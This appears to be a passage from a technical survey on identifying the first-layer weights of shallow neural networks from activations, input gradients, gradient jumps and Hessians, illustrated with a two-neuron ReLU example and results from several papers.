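Steps 4 and 5 make ICA's approximation exact. They work because, with high probability, the only weighted sums of activations that pass the test in step 4 are multiples of the neuron's own activation. In the two-neuron network, suppose a relu(w1 · x) + b relu(w2 · x) must be zero whenever the first neuron is inactive. At x = (-1, 0) the activations are (0, 0.8), so b must be zero. In general, if two neurons' rows form an angle θ, a particular one is inactive while the other is active on a fraction θ/2π of Gaussian inputs. Enough samples therefore rule out every other neuron from the sum.

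For this special case, Bakshi and colleagues prove exact recovery with high probability. The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in the sizes of the matrices and their condition numbers. The exactness result assumes a computer that handles real numbers without rounding. The ICA step depends on a guarantee originally proved for a different distribution, and they cite a personal communication for its extension to rectified Gaussian signals.

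#### Rows that are not perpendicular

If the rows of W1 are not perpendicular, the activations are dependent, and no linear unmixing can make them independent. In this case, Bakshi and colleagues use correlations between the outputs and polynomials in the inputs. These correlations contain products of each row's entries.

Second-order correlations give a weighted sum of the matrices w_i w_i^T. For the two-neuron network, this sum is proportional to w1 w1^T + w2 w2^T, which equals the identity for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors and so cannot distinguish one rotation from another. Higher-order correlations form tensors, arrays with three or more indices. A sum of third-order terms w_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ w_i, whose entries are products of three entries of w_i, determines the separate terms when the rows are linearly independent, even if they aren't perpendicular.

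The published algorithm uses third-order correlations, but for a ReLU without a bias these are zero. The reason is that

relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The ReLU is the sum of a linear part, z/2, and an even part, |z|/2. Neither part correlates with the third-order polynomial z³ - 3z when z is a standard Gaussian. *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017) points out this problem and uses fourth-order correlations instead. *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) proves that the correlations are zero at every odd order above one. Bakshi and colleagues replace the ReLU with a smooth polynomial in their analysis, but the data still come from a ReLU, so the tensor their algorithm estimates averages to zero.

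Fourth-order correlations do carry the missing information. For the two-neuron network and any unit vector u, the average of

f(x) ((u · x)⁴ - 6 (u · x)² + 3)

over Gaussian inputs is -0.399 ((w1 · u)⁴ + (w2 · u)⁴). Its size is greatest when u points along one of the neurons, in either direction, and half as great midway between them. This gives the rows up to sign.

The zeros then determine the signs. To test whether a row is w1 or -w1, we look for a nonzero weighted sum of the recorded signals that is zero wherever the candidate neuron would be inactive. Such a sum exists for w1, but for -w1 it would have to be zero wherever the first neuron is active. Inputs that activate only the first neuron force that neuron's coefficient to be zero, and inputs that activate both neurons then force the second coefficient to be zero, so no such sum exists. The final regression is the same as before.

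These later steps need only a good starting approximation, so the result does not depend on the third-order tensor. Bakshi and colleagues show that the approximation can also come from a method by Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs* (2019).

#### Noise, near-duplicates and missing outputs

Noise in the outputs obscures the zeros, so exact recovery is no longer possible. For independent noise with mean zero and no heavy tails, Bakshi and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates A and W1 to within an error ε. The number of samples it needs also grows polynomially in the noise level and 1/ε. The algorithm chooses each sign by comparing how well relu(w · x) and relu(-w · x) help to fit the outputs. Its first step is the same tensor decomposition, so it needs the same correction for ReLU.

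The dependence on the condition number of W1 is partly unavoidable. Bakshi and colleagues prove this with functions of the form

f_a(x) = (relu(x_1 + a x_2) + relu(x_1 - a x_2)) / 2

for small a. When |x_1| is greater than 2a |x_2|, both f_a and f_2a equal relu(x_1), so the sample cannot tell them apart. With a = 0.01 this happens on almost 99% of Gaussian inputs. The number of samples needed therefore grows at least in proportion to the condition number, which is 1/a here. The two networks have different rows but behave almost identically.

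Many networks also fail the requirement of at least m outputs, because they have a wide hidden layer and few outputs. Bakshi and colleagues can drop this requirement when no column of A is a non-negative multiple of another. Their method relies on inputs that activate only one neuron, so the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with m. It does not work for the two-neuron network with a single output, because both output weights are 1. If the inputs can be arbitrary and the outputs have rank below m, even deciding whether some W1 fits the data is NP-hard with two neurons, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely.

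Using zeros also works for other activation functions that output zero for negative inputs and a different positive value for each positive input. It does not work for tanh, which is zero only when its input is zero.

### Recovery from symmetric inputs

Ge and colleagues need much less from the inputs, only that x and -x are equally likely. Their starting point is a single neuron, y = relu(w · x). Averaging y x over an input and its negative gives

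(relu(w · x) x - relu(-w · x) x) / 2 = (w · x) x / 2

because relu(z) - relu(-z) = z. The ReLU has disappeared. Taking the mean over all inputs gives E[y x] = Σ w / 2, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, and so w = 2 Σ^-1 E[y x].

With several neurons, y = A relu(W1 x), and the task is to find weighted sums u · y that contain only one neuron. Ge and colleagues derive an equation between averages, involving products of up to four input and output values, that holds for any single neuron. If u · y mixes neurons with coefficients c_i, the two sides of the equation differ by

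Σ c_i c_j N_ij

summed over all pairs of neurons i < j. Here N_ij is the average of (w_i · x)(w_j · x) x ⊗ x, with only the inputs that give the two preactivations opposite signs contributing. If these N_ij are linearly independent, the difference is zero only when every product c_i c_j is zero, so at most one neuron remains.

Finding u directly requires solving a system of quadratic equations, which is hard in general. Ge and colleagues make the system linear by treating each product u_i u_j as a separate unknown. They then extract the vectors u from its solutions by computing eigenvectors. The mean of u · y gives the right sign for each u, because a ReLU's output is never negative. The formula for a single neuron then gives each row of W1.

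The inputs of +1 and -1 that defeated ICA satisfy these conditions. For the two-neuron network, the only pair contributes at x = (1, 1) and x = (-1, -1), where the preactivations have opposite signs, so N_12 is not zero. Once the method has isolated the first neuron, the average of relu(w1 · x) x over the four possible inputs is

(1.4 (1, 1) + 0.2 (-1, 1)) / 4 = (0.3, 0.4)

and doubling it gives w1 = (0.6, 0.8). Before the ReLU, ICA could find only the input axes. After it, the same four inputs determine the neurons, as long as there are two independent mixtures of the activations to work with.

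Ge and colleagues prove that the weights can be recovered exactly, up to order and scale, from exact averages when A, W1 and Σ have full rank and the N_ij are independent. When the averages are estimated from samples, polynomially many samples are enough to make the error as small as desired. In experiments with 10 and 32 neurons and random perpendicular rows, they recovered both matrices with little error once they had a few times as many samples as weights. They used gradient descent to find W1 instead of the formula, which made the method less sensitive to errors in A.

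Natural data are rarely symmetric, but someone who can run the network can add the negative of every input to the dataset, which for images means inverting the colours. Biases are harder to handle. A bias is usually treated as the weight on an input that always equals 1, but that fails here because a constant input is neither symmetric nor Gaussian. The method also needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons.

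### Good predictions without the original neurons

When Ge and colleagues made A or W1 badly conditioned, the errors in the recovered weights eventually fluctuated, but the error in the outputs stayed low. Matching a network's outputs closely is therefore weak evidence that a procedure has found its weight rows.

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating networks with a single output, no biases and non-negative output weights. This class includes the two-neuron network once its output weights are scaled to sum to at most one. The algorithm achieves any desired average squared error, even when the rows of the first-layer weight matrix are arbitrarily close together or linearly dependent. This does not contradict the lower bound of Bakshi and colleagues, because the algorithm does not have to return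 the original neurons. For a target with k neurons and d inputs, it may return up to k + min(k, d) neurons. A near-perfect copy of the two-neuron network could therefore have four hidden neurons, and reading its first-layer weights would not show that the original had two.

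## What average gradients reveal about the weights

Recovering the rows of W1 from activations required recordings of the hidden layer, or of at least as many mixed outputs as there are hidden neurons. The input gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the output changes with each input, requires less access. Anyone who can run the network can estimate it by changing each input slightly in turn. Researchers usually average these gradients over many inputs, but the average hides the individual neurons.

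### Every gradient is a weighted sum of rows

For a network with one output, the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = W1^T D(x) W2^T

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is φ'(w_i · x), the slope of the activation function at neuron i's preactivation. If a_i is neuron i's output weight, this is the same as

∇f(x) = Σ a_i φ'(w_i · x) w_i

summed over the neurons. A ReLU's slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so the gradient adds up the rows of the active neurons, each multiplied by its output weight. In the two-neuron network, only the first neuron is active at x = (1, 0), and the gradient there is w1 = (0.6, 0.8). At x = (0, 1) both are active, and the gradient is w1 + w2 = (-0.2, 1.4).

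Every input gradient lies in the row space of W1, whatever φ is. This remains true in deeper networks, because their output still depends on x only through W1 x. Gradients at enough different inputs may determine the whole row space, but they don't always. For example, a linear network with one output has the same gradient at every input, so its gradients give only one direction, however many independent rows W1 has.

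The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the mean of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)^T over the inputs. For any unit vector u, the number u^T AGOP u is the mean squared slope of f in direction u, so the AGOP's top eigenvector is the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most. Substituting the formula for the gradient gives

AGOP = W1^T M W1, with M_ij = a_i a_j E[φ'(w_i · x) φ'(w_j · x)]

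M describes the gradients with respect to the preactivations. The AGOP alone doesn't determine M, because many different pairs of M and W1 have the same product.

### The AGOP of the two-neuron network

Give the two-neuron network standard Gaussian inputs. Each neuron is then active half the time, and both are active a quarter of the time. Both output weights are 1, so

M = [1/2, 1/4; 1/4, 1/2]

and

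AGOP = [0.26, -0.07; -0.07, 0.74]

The eigenvectors are (w1 + w2)/√2, or about (-0.14, 0.99), with eigenvalue 3/4, and (w1 - w2)/√2, or about (0.99, 0.14), with eigenvalue 1/4. Both lie at 45 degrees to the lines through w1 and w2, and no direction in the plane can be farther from the nearest neuron. The AGOP correctly shows that the function is more sensitive to the second input than to the first, but its eigenvectors do not give the weights of either neuron.

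A different network can have exactly this AGOP. Call the two eigenvectors u and v, and let

g(x) = (√3/2) |u · x| + (1/2) |v · x|

Since |z| = relu(z) + relu(-z), this is a ReLU network with four hidden neurons, and their weight vectors do point along the eigenvectors. Its AGOP is (3/4) u u^T + (1/4) v v^T, the same matrix as before.

Prior knowledge helps a little. If we knew that the network had two perpendicular rows of length one and output weights of 1, we could add and subtract the eigenvectors to get w1 and w2, up to an overall sign. With three or more neurons of this kind, even that fails. Let s be the sum of the rows. Then

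AGOP = (W1^T W1 + s s^T) / 4

For 32 neurons, the AGOP's eigenvalue is 33/4 along s and 1/4 in each of the other 31 directions of the row space. Any rotation of the row space that leaves s fixed gives another perpendicular set of rows with the same AGOP.

Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained networks to imitate "teachers" of this form, and measured success by whether the leading eigenvectors of the trained network's AGOP spanned the same subspace as the teacher's rows. In all 33 configurations, the eigenvectors either spanned that subspace or were still getting closer to it, even during thousands of steps in which the loss only oscillated. For an infinitely wide ReLU network, under some conditions on how training starts, Kumar proves that the AGOP recovers the subspace exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its initial value. The AGOP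 could not have recovered anything more than the subspace and the direction s.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer. The Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that, after training,

W1^T W1 ∝ AGOP^α

for some power α > 0. It would mean that a layer amplifies each input direction according to its influence on the output. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed it with α = 1, for every layer of a network. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting smiles or neckties, the correlation between the entries of the two first-layer matrices was at least 0.97. On 121 smaller classification tasks the median correlation was above 0.85. In the latter experiments they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting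 weights before computing the Gram matrix, which removes the part of W1 that training did not produce.

The diagonal of either matrix shows which pixels a network depends on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the diagonal to find that a network trained to detect lipstick relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to just above chance. Like the heat maps of the game networks, this finding doesn't depend on the individual neurons.

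Even if the ansatz fit perfectly, it would not determine the rotation of the hidden layer, because W1 and R W1 have the same Gram matrix for any rotation R. In the minimum weight-norm solutions of a two-layer linear network, for example, W1^T W1 = V S V^T and the AGOP is V S² V^T, where S and V come from the SVD of the overall map. The ansatz therefore holds exactly with α = 1/2, but the rotation is still arbitrary.

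A kernel machine, which has no hidden neurons, can also produce the matrix. It predicts from the similarities between a new input and the training inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues alternated between fitting a kernel machine and using its AGOP to rescale the inputs. On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained network's W1^T W1. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) offers a reason, noting that the AGOP of a fitted model resembles that of the function it is learning, often after surprisingly few samples. Two models with different internal structures can therefore have similar matrices because they learned the same task.

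#### What the ansatz requires

If the rows of W1 are linearly independent, the ansatz with α = 1 is equivalent to M ∝ I, which means that the gradients with respect to the preactivations are uncorrelated across neurons and equally large on average. Rotating the hidden units turns M into R M R^T, which is still proportional to I, so this condition can't be used to choose one set of neurons over another.

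One way to get M ∝ I is to average over random output weights. If the a_i are independent with mean zero and variance one, the products a_i a_j average to zero for different neurons, and with Gaussian inputs each ReLU is active half the time. The AGOP therefore averages to W1^T W1 / 2. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks with random outer layers. This proportionality holds for every fixed W1, trained or not, so it is not evidence that the first layer has learned anything.

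The other proofs cover training that starts from W1 = 0. With a single training example x, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of x^T to every row, so W1 = c x^T for some vector c. Both matrices in the ansatz are then multiples of x x^T. The neurons differ only in their entries of c, and c affects only the scale of the two matrices.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, prove that the correlation is equivalent to an alignment between the left singular vectors of the weights and the gradients at the preactivations. This may look like information about U, the part of W1 that the Gram matrix lacks. But with W1 = U S V^T,

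AGOP = V S^T (U^T M U) S V^T

and a rotation of the hidden units changes U to R U and M to R M R^T, leaving U^T M U as it was. The alignment relates two quantities that rotate together.

### Depth and the exponent in linear networks

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the right exponent for a linear network with L layers is 1/L, provided that the layers start out balanced. Two adjacent layers are balanced if

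W_l W_l^T = W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1)

For two layers the proof is one line:

AGOP = W1^T W2^T W2 W1 = W1^T (W1 W1^T) W1 = (W1^T W1)²

Repeating the substitution in a deeper network gives (W1^T W1)^L. The result holds throughout training under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because gradient flow keeps the difference between the two sides of the balance condition constant.

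The same fact means that unbalanced layers stay unbalanced. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance in proportion to e^(-2λt), where t is the training time and λ the strength of the decay, so the ansatz becomes exact in the limit of long training. Tansley and colleagues tested these predictions with ordinary training algorithms on networks of several linear layers followed by one ReLU layer. They compared matrices within the linear part using cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that are positive multiples of each other. The similarity peaked at α = 1/L when the layers started balanced, or when they started unbalanced but the weight decay was strong enough.

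In one five-layer example, the similarity rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. The starting value matters as much as the final one, because the similarity can be high before the network has learned anything. Gram matrices and AGOPs have no negative eigenvalues, so their cosine similarity is never negative.

### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues' first counterexample is relu(x_1) + relu(x_2), which is the two-neuron network with its inputs rotated. In the version used here, W1^T W1 is the identity, while AGOP^α has eigenvalues (3/4)^α and (1/4)^α, which differ for every α > 0. No positive power of the AGOP is therefore proportional to W1^T W1. Yet the cosine similarity at α = 1/2 is 0.966, even though the AGOP has a strongly preferred direction and the Gram matrix W1^T W1 has none.

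They also show that a useless neuron can rescue the ansatz. Add a third neuron with weights w1 + w2 and an output weight of zero. The function and its AGOP stay the same, but now

W1^T W1 = [1.04, -0.28; -0.28, 2.96]

which is exactly four times the AGOP. Whether the ansatz holds therefore isn't a property of the function alone.

Some networks satisfy the ansatz automatically. One example is f(x) = ‖W1 x‖², the quadratic network that every rotation of the hidden layer leaves unchanged. Its gradient is 2 W1^T W1 x, so for white inputs the AGOP is 4 (W1^T W1)², and the ansatz holds with α = 1/2 for any W1, which means that even random weights get a perfect score. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses this exponent in its study of modular arithmetic, where most of the networks also have quadratic activations, but their output weights are trained.

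The AGOP also measures slopes, which can be large where the function barely changes. Tansley and colleagues give the example

f_n(x) = cos(n² x_1)/n + x_2

For n = 10, the first term never exceeds 0.1, so x_2 alone is a good approximation. But if x_1 is uniform between -π and π, the AGOP's diagonal entry is 50 for the first input and 1 for the second. So two functions can have nearly the same outputs but AGOPs with different top eigenvectors.

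Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the subspace spanned by the rows of W1. When Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a target function that depended on only 5 directions of a 20-dimensional input, the singular values of W1 reflected this at every depth they tried, and more clearly with more data.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an identity that must hold once training with weight decay has settled. Let ℓ_i be the loss on training example i, and suppose that training minimises

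(1/n) Σ ℓ_i + (λ/2) ‖W1‖²

plus similar penalties on the other layers. Let g_i be the gradient of ℓ_i with respect to the preactivations W1 x_i.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓ_i with respect to W1 is g_i x_i^T.
2. At a stationary point the total gradient is zero, so λ W1 + (1/n) Σ g_i x_i^T = 0.
3. Multiply on the left by W1^T. Since W1^T g_i is the gradient of ℓ_i with respect to the input, ∇_x ℓ_i, this gives

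W1^T W1 = -(1/(nλ)) Σ (∇_x ℓ_i) x_i^T

The argument requires no choice of exponent and applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix. It uses the gradient of the loss, so unlike the AGOP, it requires the training labels and the value of λ.

*FACT* (Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, compares both formulas with the actual W1^T W1 of ReLU networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the correlations, where F is the right-hand side of the theorem. At a stationary point F is symmetric and equals √(F F^T), but the two can differ before training reaches one.

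| Training data | F | √(F F^T) | √AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.899 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 10^-3 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 10^-4 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.722 |

F correlates with the Gram matrix W1^T W1 better than √AGOP does in every row except the first, where it is slightly worse. F equals the Gram matrix by algebra at any exact stationary point, so this is not quite a comparison of two hypotheses. Correlations below 1 show that training had not fully reached such a point; these runs stopped once the loss on a batch reached 0.001. Until training reaches a stationary point, F differs from W1^T W1 by W1^T times the remaining gradient, divided by λ. Dividing by λ = 10^-4 multiplies the remaining gradient by 10,000. This fits Boix-Adsera and colleagues' finding that F correlates poorly with the Gram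 matrix for most of training and then improves sharply.

They also built a dataset on which the ansatz fails badly. The target is τ x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4 with a small τ, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the function is sensitive only to x_1 and x_2, so they dominate the AGOP, which weights each input by how often it occurs. The network must still learn x_3 x_4 to fit the rare other inputs, and that term needs much larger weights. In a trained network with ten hidden neurons, the cosine similarity with W1^T W1 was 0.994 for F and less than 0.068 for the AGOP.

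Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, in a class of kernel machines, the AGOP and a matrix built from F are sums of the same terms, one for each pair of training inputs, with different coefficients. On a modular addition task, the two sets of coefficients were nearly proportional. This relationship may explain why the ansatz succeeds on ordinary data.

### Where the gradient is measured

Step 2 of the proof already contains more than the theorem. Rearranged, it reads

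W1 = -(1/(nλ)) Σ g_i x_i^T

Gradients taken at the layer's output, together with the inputs, determine W1 itself, with its rows in the correct order. The rotational ambiguity arises only in step 3, when multiplying by W1^T turns gradients at the preactivations into gradients at the input.

The two-neuron network is a stationary point for the three training examples below, with loss (f(x) - y)²/2 and λ = 0.1. Its outputs fall 0.15 short of the labels because weight decay shrinks the weights.

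| Input x | Label y | Output f(x) | Gradient at the preactivations | Gradient at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2) | 1.15 | 1 | (-0.15, 0) | -0.15 w1 |
| (-1.4, -0.2) | 1.15 | 1 | (0, -0.15) | -0.15 w2 |
| (-0.2, 1.4) | 2.15 | 2 | (-0.15, -0.15) | -0.15 (w1 + w2) |

Here nλ = 0.3. The first neuron has a nonzero gradient on the first and third examples, so its row is

0.5 (1.4, 0.2) + 0.5 (-0.2, 1.4) = (0.6, 0.8)

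and the same sum over the second and third examples gives (-0.8, 0.6). Putting the input gradients into the theorem gives the identity matrix, which is the correct Gram matrix and fits every pair of perpendicular unit rows. The AGOP over these three inputs has eigenvalues 1 and 1/3, so the ansatz fails here for every exponent, even though the network satisfies the stationarity condition exactly.

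Multiplying step 2 on the right by W1^T gives W1 W1^T, which Boix-Adsera and colleagues call the backward form. It determines the left singular vectors, up to sign and rotation among vectors with equal singular values. *The Reference Matters* (2026) finds the same division during training. To first order in the step size, each step changes W^T W through gradients at the layer's input and W W^T through gradients at its output. The step is proportional to Σ g_i x_i^T, so anyone who recorded these sums and the step sizes throughout gradient descent could calculate the total change in W1 from them, even before convergence.

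This depends on knowing which gradient belongs to which neuron. If an unknown rotation R has mixed the recorded gradients, the formula returns R W1, so the weights are again known only up to a rotation. In practice, someone who can read each neuron's gradient can usually read its weights too.

Input gradients are easier to obtain, and the table suggests that they contain more information about the weights than their averages do. The first two gradients in the table are multiples of w1 and w2, because each of those inputs activates only one neuron. Such inputs are rare in a wide layer, but the difference between two gradients can isolate a single neuron even when many are active.

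## Isolating single neurons from changes in the gradient

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the input gradient is the sum of a_i w_i over the active neurons, so it stays constant while the same neurons are active. When the input crosses the boundary w_i · x = 0, neuron i switches on or off, and the gradient jumps by a_i w_i or -a_i w_i, regardless of which other neurons are active. The AGOP loses these jumps because it averages the outer products of gradients from both sides of every boundary into one matrix.

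The boundaries of the two-neuron network are the lines through the origin perpendicular to w1 and w2. They divide the plane into four regions, with gradients 0, w1, w2 and w1 + w2. The table follows the input x = (t, 1) as t increases.

| Part of the line | Active neurons | Gradient | Jump on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| t < -1.33 | Second | (-0.8, 0.6) | |
| -1.33 < t < 0.75 | Both | (-0.2, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) = w1 |
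| t > 0.75 | First | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, -0.6) = -w2 |

The last jump has the opposite sign to w2 because the second neuron switches off there. You can't tell from the jump alone whether a neuron switched on or off. Since relu(z) and relu(-z) differ by the linear function z, swapping one for the other changes the gradient equally on both sides of the boundary and leaves the jump the same. Each crossing therefore determines one row only up to sign.

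### Exact recovery from a few gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt et al., 2018) turns this observation into an algorithm with a proof. The algorithm applies to ReLU networks with one output and no biases, and it can query the output and the gradient at any input. The rows of W1 must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as hidden neurons. They must also have length one, which is only a convention for ReLU networks.

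The first stage finds the rows up to sign:

1. Choose a random line x = u + t v, where u and v are Gaussian vectors. With probability one, it crosses every neuron's boundary exactly once.
2. Take a long interval of the line and compare the gradients at its ends and its midpoint. Keep a half whose ends have different gradients, and repeat until the interval is very short.
3. Record the difference between the gradients at the two ends. If the interval contains only one crossing, this is a_i w_i or -a_i w_i.
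4. Continue along the line until there are m recorded vectors z_1, ..., z_m.

The second stage finds the signs. For each z_i, the network contains either relu(z_i · x) or relu(-z_i · x), with a coefficient of 1 or -1. The algorithm evaluates f at m inputs from a single region and at their negatives, which gives 2m linear equations for the 2m possible coefficients. Linear independence ensures only one solution. In the example, z_1 = w1 and z_2 = -w2. The outputs at (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) are 1.4 and 1.3, and the outputs at the negatives of these inputs are both zero. The only solution is relu(z_1 · x) + relu(-z_2 · x), which is the original network.

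Milli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the algorithm recovers f exactly from O(m log(m/δ)) queries, and that it reports any failure. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs d, because each gradient contains d numbers. It is also close to optimal, since the network has dm + m parameters. Someone who sees only outputs has to estimate the gradients, which takes O(dm log(m/δ)) queries.

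The theorem implies that exact gradients at well-chosen inputs determine W1 up to the order and scale of its rows. One output is enough, whereas the recovery methods for mixed activations needed at least m. Only the second stage uses linear independence. The first stage works even with more neurons than input dimensions, provided that no two rows are parallel, but it does not determine the signs.

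### Deeper ReLU networks

Suppose the two-neuron network is the first part of a deeper one, and a neuron in the second hidden layer has the preactivation

relu(w1 · x) + relu(w2 · x) - 1

Where only the first neuron in the first layer is active, the second-layer neuron's boundary is the line w1 · x = 1. Where both first-layer neurons are active, it is the line (w1 + w2) · x = 1. The second-layer neuron's boundary bends where it meets the boundary of the second neuron in the first layer, while the first-layer boundaries are straight.

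Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that this holds for almost all fully connected ReLU networks in which neighbouring regions have different linear functions. Each boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Their algorithm uses only the network's outputs:

1. Search along long lines, far from the origin, for points where the slope of the output changes.
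2. Find more such points close to each one, and fit a flat hyperplane through them.
3. Test distant points on the hyperplane. If the slope changes there too, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron, and its equation gives that neuron's weights and bias up to scale and sign.
4. Follow the other boundaries to the places where they bend. The size of each bend gives a weight between two layers, and together the bends settle the signs left open in the layer before.

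In the example, the direction perpendicular to the boundary changes from that of w1 to that of w1 + w2. Anyone who already knows w1 and w2 can infer that the second-layer neuron weights them equally.

Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers to very high accuracy, using a number of queries proportional to the layer's width. They also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, apart from a small fraction of weights in some runs. Some weights cannot be found because the boundaries of the two neurons they connect never meet. If a second-layer neuron is active only when a certain first-layer neuron is inactive, small changes to the weight between them do not affect the output.

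### Why several Hessians reveal more than one

The gradient of a tanh network changes gradually, so there are no jumps to find. The Hessian ∇²f(x), the matrix of second derivatives, measures this gradual change. Differentiating the formula for the gradient once more gives

∇²f(x) = Σ a_i φ''(w_i · x) w_i w_i^T = W1^T C(x) W1

where C(x) is a diagonal matrix with entries c_i = a_i φ''(w_i · x). Each w_i w_i^T has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here w_i. It is the same for w_i and -w_i, so the sign is again missing.

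A single Hessian leaves much the same ambiguity as the Gram matrix. If all the c_i are positive, then

W1^T C W1 = (R √C W1)^T (R √C W1)

for every rotation R, so many sets of rows fit equally well. But moving to another input changes the coefficients and leaves the rows alone. Suppose that W1 is square and invertible, and that H and H' are Hessians at two inputs, with coefficient matrices C and C'. If H' is invertible,

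H H'^-1 = W1^T C C'^-1 (W1^T)^-1

The rows w_i are therefore eigenvectors of H H'^-1, with eigenvalues c_i/c'_i. If these ratios are all different, two Hessians determine every row up to sign and scale.

Replacing relu with tanh in the two-neuron network gives an example. At x = (-0.2, 1.4) both preactivations equal one, and the Hessian is -0.64 times the identity, which fits any pair of perpendicular rows. At x = (1, 0) the coefficients are -0.76 and 0.74, and the Hessian is

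[0.20, -0.72; -0.72, -0.22]

Its eigenvectors are w1 and w2. Averaging the Hessians over Gaussian inputs would lose this information, because the second derivative of tanh is odd and the average for this network is therefore zero. For Gaussian inputs, the second-order correlations used with mixed activations are such averages, so those methods had to use higher orders.

### Searching the span of the Hessians

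Eigenvectors are unreliable when two eigenvalues are close together, so an unlucky choice of inputs can spoil a method based on one or two matrices. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2019), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, instead collect many Hessians and search the whole space that they span:

1. Estimate gradients at random points on the unit sphere from small changes to the input. Their top m singular vectors approximate the row space of W1, and restricting f to this space reduces the number of inputs from d to m.
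2. Estimate Hessians at random points of the smaller space, and write each one out as a long vector. The top m singular vectors approximate the span of the matrices w_i w_i^T.
3. Search this span for matrices that are close to rank one.
4. Take the leading eigenvector of each as a row of W1, up to sign.

Using gradients to find the subspace first makes it much easier to recover the individual rows from changes in the gradient. With 784 inputs and 20 neurons, estimating a Hessian within the subspace takes 231 evaluations of f instead of 308,505.

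Step 3 works because the rank of Σ c_i w_i w_i^T equals the number of nonzero coefficients when the rows are linearly independent. The only rank-one matrices in the exact span are therefore multiples of the w_i w_i^T. To find them, Fornasier and colleagues maximize the largest singular value over matrices whose squared entries sum to at most one. If the rows are perpendicular and have length one, the singular values are the |c_i|, and the squares of the c_i also sum to at most one. The largest singular value is then at most one, and it equals one only when one coefficient is 1 or -1 and the others are zero.

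The algorithm multiplies the largest singular value by a constant, rescales the matrix, projects it back onto the span and repeats these steps. With a constant of two, coefficients of (0.8, 0.6) become (0.94, 0.35) after one iteration and (0.98, 0.18) after two. Each run finds one row, and different random starts lead to different rows.

The guarantee for this search requires nearly perpendicular rows, but a whitening step extends it to any linearly independent rows. The span contains a positive definite matrix G = Σ g_i w_i w_i^T, with every g_i positive. If T G T^T = I, the vectors √g_i T w_i are perpendicular and have length one, so we can apply T, run the search, and then undo T. This whitening makes the rows of W1 perpendicular and does not use the covariance of the data. With it, third-order tensors aren't needed even when the original rows aren't perpendicular.

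#### Conditions and error bounds

The theorem allows each neuron to have its own unknown activation function, as long as it has three continuous derivatives. The rows must be linearly independent. The AGOP over the unit sphere must have rank m, and so must the corresponding average for Hessians written out as vectors. If n is the number of random points, the method uses at most

n [(d + 1) + (m + 1)(m + 2)/2]

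evaluations of f. It then finds all the rows up to sign, with a total error of order ε, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with n. Taking more points makes success more likely but doesn't make the answer more accurate. The accuracy depends on the step size used to estimate the derivatives, and the error grows as the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the two averages approach zero.

#### The 20-neuron experiment

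Fornasier and colleagues tested the method on tanh networks with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and random weights, biases and output weights. They ran 60 trials for each combination of the number of Hessians and the rows' distance from perpendicular. In each trial they started the search 180 times and counted a row as found if any result was within 0.05 of it, up to sign.

About 20 Hessians were enough to find all 20 rows with high probability, and fewer than 20 cannot span the required space. The search succeeded even when the rows were much further from perpendicular than the theory allows, and every vector it returned was apparently close to a true row. It returns the same rows repeatedly, so finding all 20 takes about 72 runs on average if every row is equally likely.

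They also fitted networks to the same data by gradient descent, supplying the correct biases and output weights so that only W1 was unknown. About 50 evaluations of f were enough to reach a low mean squared error, but the fitted weights never came close to the true W1, and the largest error on new inputs stayed well above zero. The Hessian method recovered W1 consistently once it had enough Hessians. Gradient descent ran for only 1,000 steps at a fixed step size, so the comparison does not show that it would always fail.

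### More neurons than inputs

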